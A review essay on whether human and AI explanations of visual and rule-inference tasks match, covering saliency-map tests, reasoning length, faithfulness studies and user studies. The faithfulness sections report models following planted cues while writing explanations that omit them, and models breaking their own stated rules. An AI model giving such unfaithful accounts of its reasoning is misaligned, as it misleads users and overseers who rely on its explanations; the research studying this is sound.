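In *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, a Vision Sciences Society conference abstract, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) consider both Bubbles and classification images too limited to approximate human explanations reliably. Classification images, a related method, add random noise to pictures to find which noise changes the viewer's answers. The researchers instead keep only the pixels that saliency maps from the network ResNet-50 mark as most informative, then test how well another solver recognises the objects from those pixels. If the same masked images are easy for both solvers, the solvers may be using the same features.

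So far, Alghetaa and colleagues have used AlexNet as the other solver, in place of people. The two networks' results correlated at 0.65, which they describe as strong alignment and as preparation for a study with human participants. But AlexNet is a doubtful stand-in for people. In the error-consistency results, its errors had little in common with theirs, and networks in general resembled one another far more than they resembled people. The correlation shows that the method can detect similarity between two networks, but we learn almost nothing about people from it.

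Changing a feature can reveal more than hiding it. In the figure with two red circles, painting one blue would reverse the network's answer but not the person's. Cue-conflict images apply the same idea to photographs, and the texture bias they revealed in networks is a much more specific finding than a *κ* of 0.07.

### Watching people infer a rule

All these tests use final answers. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, recorded the steps people took to reach their answers. They gave 75 ARC problems, a selection they call CogARC, to 40 people under supervision and 220 online. The online version put the examples and the answer grid on separate screens, and the software recorded, to the millisecond, when people switched between them and when they coloured each cell. People had three attempts at each problem and on average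 solved 89.5% of the problems under supervision and 80.1% online.

Most of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the rule. Online, people typically took about 25 seconds to colour their first cell, and longer on harder problems (*r* = 0.69). The number of unnecessary edits was unrelated to difficulty (*r* = −0.01). Grid size and the number of colours were also unrelated to difficulty. As the session went on, people started sooner but became slightly less accurate, so practice with earlier rules did not seem to help them find new ones.

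To measure how similarly people approached a problem, Ahn and colleagues divided the number of edits two people shared by the number that either had made, the same calculation as intersection over union for saliency maps. The overlap was much lower on harder problems (*r* = −0.83), which they interpret as more varied strategies. But some of this drop must occur because people submit a wider variety of grids when a problem is hard, and different grids require colouring different cells.

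Their data on wrong answers are more useful for comparing processes. Even the smallest grid in the set, with nine cells and ten colours, can be filled in a billion ways, so people rarely produce the same wrong grid by accident. Yet on some problems, many people gave the same wrong answer. In one that required completing a rotating pattern, 54 people got it right on the first attempt, but three wrong grids were together more common than the correct one. The examples apparently suggested other rules to many people. Researchers could give the same problems to AI models and check whether they produce these grids too. This would be a stricter test than error consistency, because two solvers would have to make the same mistake, not just fail on the same problem.

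Solvers who submit the same wrong grid might still have reached it by different steps. On the rotating pattern, some people went straight to the same wrong grid, while others tried something else first and started again. On another problem, where the rule was to turn every connected group of fewer than three tiles green, most people moved quickly to either the right answer or one of two common wrong ones. Edit records have limits, since two people with the same rule may colour the cells in a different order, and a language model that writes out a finished grid leaves no edits to compare.

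### Response times and the length of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its processing time depends largely on the hardware, so researchers instead count the tokens, or pieces of words, in those steps and compare the total with how long people take.

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in which de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues compared the time people took with the number of tokens models used on seven types of problem. Within each type, the problems that took people longer also tended to need more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and ARC grids were the most demanding. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation within types as 0.57 and the correlation across types as 0.97. The correlation across types is less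 conclusive than it seems because it rests on only seven points, with very easy problems at one end and ARC at the other.

Such a correlation shows that the same problems are demanding for people and for a model, which is informative because nobody had trained the models to match people's response times. It does not show that they take the same steps. To check whether the two halves of a grid are mirror images, a person might compare them as whole pictures while a model goes through the digits row by row, and both would need longer for a bigger or more complicated grid. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which found a similar parallel in decisions about moderating online content, also warns that correlations do not establish any connection between the underlying algorithms. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that the parallel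 is in what a problem demands, not in the algorithm that solves it.

The length of the problem can produce much of the correlation by itself, because people need time to read a long item and models often repeat parts of it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), length alone correlated with people's response times at 0.669. Suppose reasoning length correlated with response time at 0.57 and with item length at 0.7. Removing the influence of item length would leave a correlation of

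(0.57 − 0.669 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.669²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.19

The paper corrected for length in its own data, and the relationship remained highly significant for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so length did not fully explain it.

Hu and Wang looked for a more detailed match by varying one source of difficulty at a time in arithmetic problems, such as whether a sum requires carrying. Two models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when problems were written in digits but not in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. This is harder to explain by a general tendency to write at length. They also report that when smaller models learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, the average correlation with people fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although their output kept the form of extended reasoning.

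They also argue that the match is stable because it hardly changed when they told the models to reason more or less. This evidence is weak, since the instruction barely changed the number of tokens on arithmetic problems. They left out ARC, arguing that it depends on visual and spatial assumptions, so their results do not extend to the only visual task among the original seven.

Other tasks show a much weaker match. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely a conclusion was, and the correlation between a model's reasoning length and people's response times was at most 0.25. Reasoning length correlated more strongly with how much people disagreed about an item, at up to 0.50. Long reasoning may therefore sometimes reflect an ambiguous question, which each person can still answer quickly.

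*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tests a more specific prediction with a controlled visual task. People find a red object among blue ones about equally fast however many objects there are, but each added object slows them down when they look for a red circle among red squares and blue circles. If a model also searches object by object, its reasoning should get longer as objects are added to the second kind of display, but not the first. Both kinds of display can contain the same number of objects, so that number alone cannot explain a difference between them. The study compares six model configurations with about 75,910 human trials and finds that the models match people in some ways and differ in others.

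## Does a stated explanation reflect how the answer was reached?

If a person and an AI model both give roundness as their reason for accepting a figure, their agreement is evidence of a shared process only if both explanations are faithful. The model may have used colour and written "round" because people usually give that reason. Disagreement can also mislead. If two solvers both use colour but one mistakenly reports using shape, they will seem to differ. Researchers who compare explanations therefore need to know how far they can trust those from people as well as those from models.

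### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often cannot identify what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by at a store said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

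They also describe an experiment by Maier that is closer to solving a visual puzzle. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord in motion, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

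Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their answers by judging which causes would be plausible, not by observing the process behind the answer. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read the description apparently knew no more about its influence than those who were guessing.

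On this view, people's reports are right when the real cause is also an obvious and plausible one. "Because it is round" should usually be correct on a simple sorting task, but a person would probably miss a subtler influence, such as a figure's resemblance to the one before it. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often people misreport their reasons in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Someone could, for instance, know that she chose a pair because it felt softer without knowing that its position made it seem softer.

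In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested explanations of a choice more directly. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, and their reasons were about as specific and confident as their reasons for real choices. The fluency of an explanation is therefore not evidence that it reflects how the choice was made, though the experiment doesn't show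 that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task, which is why thinking aloud is useful. Reports become less reliable when people have to reconstruct their thoughts later, or when they are asked for causes they never attended to. The question about the stockings had both problems. Someone who sorts Kandinsky Figures while saying "two circles, but different colours" provides better evidence than someone who writes down a reason at the end. Thinking aloud still misses steps that are too quick to notice, and nobody can report how they recognised a circle.

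The people in the ConceptARC and H-ARC studies described their rules after answering, so their descriptions are the less reliable kind. But a stated rule is easier to check than a stated cause, because researchers can apply the rule to new grids and compare the results with the person's own answers.

### Would an untrained network produce the same map?

A saliency map can look convincing even when it reflects little about the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of maps that resemble an edge detector's output. These maps trace the outlines of objects, which seems sensible to a viewer, but an edge detector produces the same outlines whatever the network has learned.

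*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test of whether a saliency map reflects how a network reached its answer. Researchers make a saliency map, replace the network's trained weights with random ones, and make the map again. If the two maps look alike, the first one cannot have depended much on what the network learned.

Their illustration is a model with two inputs:

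*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose *x*₁ measures how red an object is and *x*₂ how round it is. A model that sorts by colour might have the weights (1, 0). Its gradient is also (1, 0), which correctly shows that the model relies on redness. If random weights of (−0.2, 0.7) replace the trained ones, the gradient changes to (−0.2, 0.7), so it passes the test. A method that drew the object's outline would fail because it would give the same picture for both sets of weights.

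Adebayo and colleagues randomise all of a network's weights at once, randomise them layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test in which researchers train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It reports that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back through the network and discards negative values, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

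If a method fails the test, its maps are no evidence of how a particular network reached its answer, even if they match human attention perfectly. Passing is much less conclusive, because it shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights. They could still misrepresent what the network used.

The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, where only one object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this time. Its maps highlighted the shape for a network trained to name shapes and the digit for a network trained to name digits, and both maps looked different from that of a random network. If an image contains only one object, almost any method will highlight it, so a trained network and a random one can easily produce similar maps.

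### CLEVR-XAI: does the map mark the right object?

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) also took advantage of scenes with several objects. They generated 10,000 CLEVR-style scenes and recorded which pixels belonged to each object. They then wrote 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere's pixels form a mask, and a good saliency map should concentrate inside it. Another 100,000 questions involve several objects.

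Their first measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = *R*within / *R*total

The second, relevance rank accuracy, ignores how large the values are. If the mask has *K* pixels, it takes the *K* pixels with the highest relevance and counts how many are inside the mask:

rank accuracy = |*P*top *K* ∩ *GT*| / |*GT*|

Here *P*top *K* is the set of the *K* most relevant pixels and *GT* is the mask.

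Suppose an image has eight pixels and the sphere covers three of them. The map gives the sphere's pixels the values 5, 2 and 0.5, and the other five pixels 1.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The total is 10, of which 7.5 lies on the sphere, so the mass accuracy is 0.75. The three highest values are 5, 2 and 1.5, two of which are on the sphere, so the rank accuracy is 2/3. If the value of 1.5 rose to 11.5, the mass accuracy would fall to 7.5/20, or 0.375, while the rank accuracy would stay the same. Mass accuracy is therefore more sensitive to a few very high values outside the object.

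Arras and colleagues applied a range of saliency methods to a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average scores for some of these methods on the questions the network got right.

| Method | Mass on the right object | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
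| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Arras and colleagues point out that this result is the opposite of what the randomisation test suggested. Guided Backpropagation does fairly well here despite failing that test, while Grad-CAM passed it and comes last. They suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction the map is supposed to explain. Guided Backpropagation does more than trace edges, because most of the relevance it puts on objects is on the one in the question, whereas an edge detector would treat all the objects alike.

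Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to the way it averages gradients over the image. Its coarse grid probably contributes too, since its rank accuracy is much better for large objects. Some of Grad-CAM's poor match with human gaze in Qi and colleagues' study could therefore come from the method rather than the network.

The ranking needs some caution, partly because Samek helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranked first. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions, and settings can matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image emerges from a plain baseline image, had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with a baseline of average colour but 0.27 with the usual black one. Someone applying it to a tissue slide would have no mask to show which baseline was better.

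A more basic objection is that the mask shows which object the network should have used, not necessarily the one it used. Suppose the scene also contains a cyan cylinder, and both it and the tiny cyan sphere are metal. A network that responds to anything cyan might rely on the cylinder and correctly answer "metal". A faithful map would then mark the cylinder and score 0, while a method that always marked the object in the question would score 1, whatever the network had used.

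Arras and colleagues reply that the answer to a question about colour can only be found on the object. When they used only those questions, the scores hardly changed, with the best method rising from 0.85 to 0.87. They conclude that the network mainly uses the right object whatever the question. This argument is a little circular because it relies on the maps whose accuracy is in doubt. The accuracy of the network's answers is better support, since a network that often used the wrong object would make more mistakes in scenes with random properties. The masks are therefore reasonable for comparing average scores, but a low score on one image could mean either a bad map or a faithful map of a shortcut.

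### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers can test a written explanation by adding something to the image or question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond What They Say*, using scenes of coloured polygons. A typical question asks for the colour of the polygon with eight sides. The researchers added a misleading cue, either a set of marks on the image or a written hint, that pointed to a wrong option without altering the polygon.

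The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues.

| Cue | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 | 40 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 | 6 |

With marks alone, the model usually explained its answer as if it had seen the wrong colour. People in the stocking study similarly left out the influence that the researchers had introduced. Adding the written hint made the model's explanations much more open about what had influenced it, but it still chose the wrong answer at least as often. The rise in wrong answers from 44 to 49 is less certain than the increase in openness, because it might be due to chance given the many comparisons in the study.

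Most of the added disclosure concerned the written hint. Of the explanations for the 49 wrong answers, 35 mentioned only that hint, and only eight mentioned the marks. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite earlier work by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which also found that models were less likely to mention subtle biases in an image than explicit ones in text. The model may not have recognised the marks as a hint, in which case it could not have reported them as one. Mentioning a hint is also not the same as admitting its influence, since a model can mention a hint, claim to ignore it and follow it anyway. When the researchers asked the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors fell from six in 40 to none, but the model still got 39 of the 40 wrong.

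Cues of this kind are artificial. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead removes a real object from a photograph with an image editor. If removing a backpack changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. The study tested eight open models on 5,307 pairs of images. It measured the change in the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers:

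shift = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit. If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the shift is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. The study then correlated the shift with whether an explanation mentioned the object.

The correlations were positive but low. They averaged 0.30 and 0.26 for the two sets of photographs when models explained an answer they had already given, and 0.20 and 0.13 when models reasoned in writing before answering. This is the reverse of what Ericsson and Simon would recommend for people. Correlations may be lower for models that reason first because they describe much of the scene, including objects that turn out not to matter, whereas a model that has already answered can pick out what supports its answer.

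A simpler test in the same study counted a failure only if the edit changed the model's top answer and the explanations left out the removed object. Average scores were between about 0.90 and 0.95, mainly because the edits rarely changed the top answer, which shows how easily a measure can make a model look better than it is. To check whether image editing itself caused the shifts, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 images without removing anything. For one model, the average shift was 0.035 after redrawing and 0.096 after a removal.

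The study also changed the colour of objects in a small set of images, but it counted an explanation as mentioning the change if it mentioned the object at all. An explanation that mentioned an apple but not its colour would pass, so this version has the same weakness as a saliency map.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this with models that reason with both text and pieces of the image. Changing the text altered the answers considerably, but changing the visual parts had almost no effect, which suggests that the models made little use of them when answering.

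### Why following the stated rule is not enough

Beger and colleagues compared each rule that a model wrote for a ConceptARC puzzle with the grid it produced. The grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

If a model's output grid follows its stated rule, that is some evidence that the model used the rule, because a model that wrote rules unrelated to its answers would fail this check. But a rule can be consistent with one output without describing how the model reached it. In the puzzle about a strip of colours, a model could use the shortcut based on digits but write that it had returned the middle colour. Its grid would still follow the stated rule on any strip where both rules give the same answer. A model could also find the answer first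 and then write a rule to fit it.

Checking whether the stated rule produces the model's grid is more informative when the grid is wrong. Most sensible rules lead to the correct grid, so a correct grid is weak evidence for any one of them. If a model states an odd rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that the rule implies, it probably used something close to that rule. For correct answers, researchers need new grids on which the stated rule and its likely alternatives give different results.

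### Changing what the explanation names, and what it omits

On a controlled visual task, researchers can test an explanation by editing the image twice. First they change only the property the explanation names, which should change the answer. Then they restore that property and change only a property the explanation omits, which should leave the answer the same.

Suppose a solver accepts a red circle "because it is round". Changing its shape gives a red square, and changing its colour gives a blue circle. As before, the answers to these two images show which of four rules the solver used. The table also shows what each rule would mean for the explanation.

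| Rule actually used | Red square | Blue circle | What is wrong with "because it is round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "round" | rejects | accepts | Nothing |
| "red" | accepts | rejects | It names the wrong property |
| "red and round" | rejects | rejects | It leaves out colour |
| "red or round" | accepts | accepts | It leaves out that red would have been enough |

In the last case, the answer depends on both shape and colour, even though changing only one of them doesn't alter it. Changing both produces a blue square, which the solver rejects.

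When a person and an AI model both explain their answers with "round", researchers can give them the same test to check whether those answers depend on shape and not on colour. If both pass, the explanation is accurate for both. If only the person passes, the model gave the same explanation but reached its answers differently.

Editing one property of a figure often changes another. A square as wide as the circle has about 27% more area, and a square with the same area is about 11% narrower. A solver that goes by size might respond to either difference, so it is best to test both squares. Researchers should also collect the answers to the edited figures separately from the explanation. A person who has just said "because it is round" may accept the blue circle to be consistent, and a model may do the same if its explanation is still in the conversation.

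A solver that passes the test could still depend on a property that nobody thought to change. The test shows only what an answer depends on, not the steps that led to it.

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) come close to running this test on people and models together. The study used 173 people and five vision-language models. The researchers coloured part of each line drawing and asked, for example, "What color is the apple in the image?" They also asked how much of an object must be coloured before it counts as having that colour. The named property is therefore the share of the object that is coloured. The omitted property is the kind of object, either something with a typical colour, such as an apple, or a plain shape.

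People's answers depended on how much of the drawing was coloured, not on what it showed. But they switched from "white" to the colour well below the thresholds they stated. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings said 60% on average but switched at about 33%. Those who stated it afterwards said 52% but switched at about 26%. For drawings that were about half coloured, people followed their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time.

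Nemitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are faithful to their rules and only overestimate how much colour they see. This seems too generous. They did not ask participants to estimate the coloured area, and the earlier research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%. Even if that means 20 percentage points, a drawing that is 33% coloured would look 53% coloured, still short of 60%. When they score people against thresholds inferred from people's own answers, consistency rises above 80%, but anyone who answers fairly steadily would do well by that standard, whereas they scored the models against the thresholds the models stated.

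A more convincing difference is that the models left an object's typical colour out of their rules although it affected their answers, whereas the participants named the right property but gave the wrong number. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with typical colours, although it could estimate the coloured area accurately. In one case, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that an apple was mostly white, and answered "red". When the amount of visible colour was equal, all five models broke their rules more often for objects in their typical colours than for plain shapes, by 5 to 32 percentage points. For people, the difference was 2 points in the other direction and could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest gap of the five models and, like the people, never gave a colour to a drawing that had none.

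## Do humanlike explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can be faithful but useless. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's parameters would contain everything needed to predict its answers, but no reader could make sense of it. Researchers can check whether an explanation helps by asking readers what they think of it, testing whether they can now predict the system's answers, or measuring whether they do their own task better.

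These measures can give different results. "Because it is round" would probably get good ratings as an explanation of the classifier that sorts by colour, but a reader who believed it would be wrong about every blue circle.

### What people say about an explanation

Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale to measure causability from users' own ratings. A user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. In the published example, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure.

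| Statement, shortened | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all relevant causal factors | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand them | 5 |
| They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use them with what I already knew | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
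| Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references | 4 |
| I received them promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50 = 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, so 0.86 does not mean 86% of the way from worst to best. Someone who was neutral about everything would give 0.6.

The example involves no images, and one person's opinion of one tool cannot validate a scale. It also shows how little the score depends on causal understanding, which the scale is named after. If the doctor had strongly disagreed that the explanations helped with causality, the score would still have been 39/50, or 0.78. Agreeing with any statement raises the score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will give high scores. The System Usability Scale, on which Holzinger and colleagues modelled theirs, reduces this problem by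 alternating positive and negative statements.

Holzinger and colleagues concede that such ratings only rank responses. The step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but adding up the ratings treats the steps as equal. The group said in 2020 that they were working on an evaluation in medicine.

Later work has examined the scale's wording more than its accuracy. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which experts judged how suitable each statement was. The developers dropped the statement about whether most people would learn quickly and reworded three others, including the one about causality. This review checked the scale's content but does not show that people who give high scores understand a system better. *APOLLO* (2024) used the scale to compare warnings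 about phishing emails, which shows that the scale is practical but doesn't validate it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) says the scale's designers put brevity ahead of absolute validity. It also mentions a 12-item alternative that Vilone and Longo published in 2023.

### What people can predict

A simulatability test measures how well someone who has seen a model's explanations can predict its answers. It resembles the game in which a builder had to solve an ARC task from a stranger's description, except that the aim is to predict the model's answer, right or wrong.

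Colin and colleagues showed people five images with a network's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each. People then predicted the network's answers to seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map might give away the answer without teaching anything about the network. Each person did this three times. If *ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who has seen *K* images with explanations, *ψ*⁽⁰⁾ a person who has seen the same images without them, and *f* the network, the usefulness of the explanations is

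Utility-*K* = P(*ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(*ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. Suppose people learn about the colour classifier from red circles and blue squares, and the test also includes blue circles and red squares, with equal numbers of all four. Without an explanation, half the people might guess that the classifier sorts by colour and get every answer right, while the other half guess that it sorts by shape and get half right. Their average accuracy would be 75%. If everyone read and believed the explanation "because it is red", the utility would be 1/0.75 = 1.33. If everyone believed "because it is round", it would be 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

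The experiment used three pairs of categories, with about 240 people for each. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople could not tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who simply named the animal correctly would predict the network's answer only half the time. The table gives the utility of some of the methods, averaged over the three tests.

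| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching regions, unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies. By the last test, people who had seen its maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. For the leaves, the plain gradient did best, and Grad-CAM was not significantly better than no explanation. No method helped with the foxes.

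Faithfulness did not explain these differences. Colin and colleagues scored the maps' faithfulness with the deletion test and found at most a weak relationship with utility, possibly a negative one. But utility fell as the marked regions of the two categories became more alike. They attribute this to maps showing which regions influenced the network's output, but not which features in those regions mattered. Viewers can easily recognise snow behind a husky as a clue, whereas a bright patch on a fox's ear does not show them which feature of the ear mattered. The evidence for this explanation comes from only three pairs of categories, which also differed in other ways.

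### When people believe wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people tell a network's right answers from its wrong ones. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who trained networks on same-different problems.) They ran 19 small studies with a total of 950 people, mostly using photographs of birds that a layperson would find hard to identify. They tested four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the network treats as typical.

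In one task, people saw an answer with its explanation and said whether they thought the answer was right. With Grad-CAM's maps, they believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the explanations helped them very little in deciding when to trust the network. If a network were right 80% of the time and people accepted its answers at these rates, 81% of the accepted answers would be right.

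Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what supports a belief one already holds. That is plausible, but no group judged the answers without explanations, so the study does not show how much of the trust came from the explanations. People might have trusted the answers because they assumed that a bird classifier is usually right.

In another task, people had to pick the correct answer from four options, each shown with its own map but no name. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They were better at picking the network's answer, which they did 53.6% of the time even when it was wrong, so predicting a system's answer is not the same as being able to correct it.

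People's opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their performance with them. They rated their own understanding between fair and good, and slightly lower after seeing their results. They also said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the task was.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the questions in *HIVE* are poorly suited to prototype methods. People give unreliable answers, it argues, when asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and the display left out information the networks use. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not those for heat maps. More generally, both *HIVE* and the study by Colin and colleagues tested only image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. A vision-language model that explains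 its answers in sentences might help its users more, or mislead them more easily.

### What people can do

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, the psychologist Romy Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. She counted only measures of performance, such as accuracy or speed, and not ratings of trust or quality. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55% had at least one condition in which explanations improved performance, 30% had one in which they worsened it, and 70% had one in which they had no effect. The figures overlap because one study can report all three results. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

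Whether heat maps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in the AI, such as a reliance on the background, and rarely helped when people had to classify the images themselves. This is hardly surprising for everyday objects, which people recognise easily without a map. But the maps did not usually help doctors with medical images or experts searching sonar images for mines either. Müller's explanation is that a map helps when the hard part is knowing where to look. Someone estimating a person's age already knows to look at the face, but needs to know what the wrinkles imply.

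Learning new categories was an exception. In two studies, people who saw saliency maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better when tested later.

The review also gives evidence of overreliance, where people accept a system's answers when they should not. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Another study found that maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence answers and less with its high-confidence ones. In a related problem, some professional developers who used maps to find faults stopped searching once they had found an apparent fault in a few examples.

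### Image segments chosen by people and by AI

Most of these studies show people an AI's explanation without comparing it with a human one, but Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and hid all but the most important 5% of each. They used four methods to choose that 5%. Two relied on data from 25 people, either eye-tracking recordings of them looking at the relevant areas or outlines they drew around those areas. The other two, Grad-CAM and XRAI, explained the answers of the network ResNet-152. XRAI divides an image into regions and scores each one as a whole.

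In the first experiment, 24 people read a label, such as "desert", and then said whether the visible segment matched it. They could often answer by elimination, since a dark rectangle is not part of a desert even if they couldn't tell it was a computer screen. In the second experiment, another 24 people did the same task, but every wrong label came from the most similar category, so the only wrong label for a lighthouse was "windmill". The table shows their error rates. The last column shows how often the network, given the same segments, ranked the correct category in its top five out of 365 categories.

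| Segment chosen by | People's errors, lighthouses and windmills | People's errors, rooms | People's errors, landscapes | Network's success, lighthouses and windmills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| People's drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

On average, people did better with segments chosen by other people. But they did just as well with Grad-CAM's segments for rooms, where Grad-CAM tended to highlight objects such as the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI tended to highlight chair seats and windows. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the base and left out the more distinctive top. In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each segment depicted its category, and the ratings followed much the same pattern as the errors.

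The network did best with people's drawings, even though the XAI segments came from the network itself. It did much worse with gaze, which people found about as easy as drawings. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered patches in the gaze segments were the cause. The percentages come from only 20 images, and a photograph that is 95% black is unlike anything in the network's training. With 5% of each image visible, the network recognised no rooms. With more visible, it recognised rooms best from XRAI's segments, which people had found hardest.

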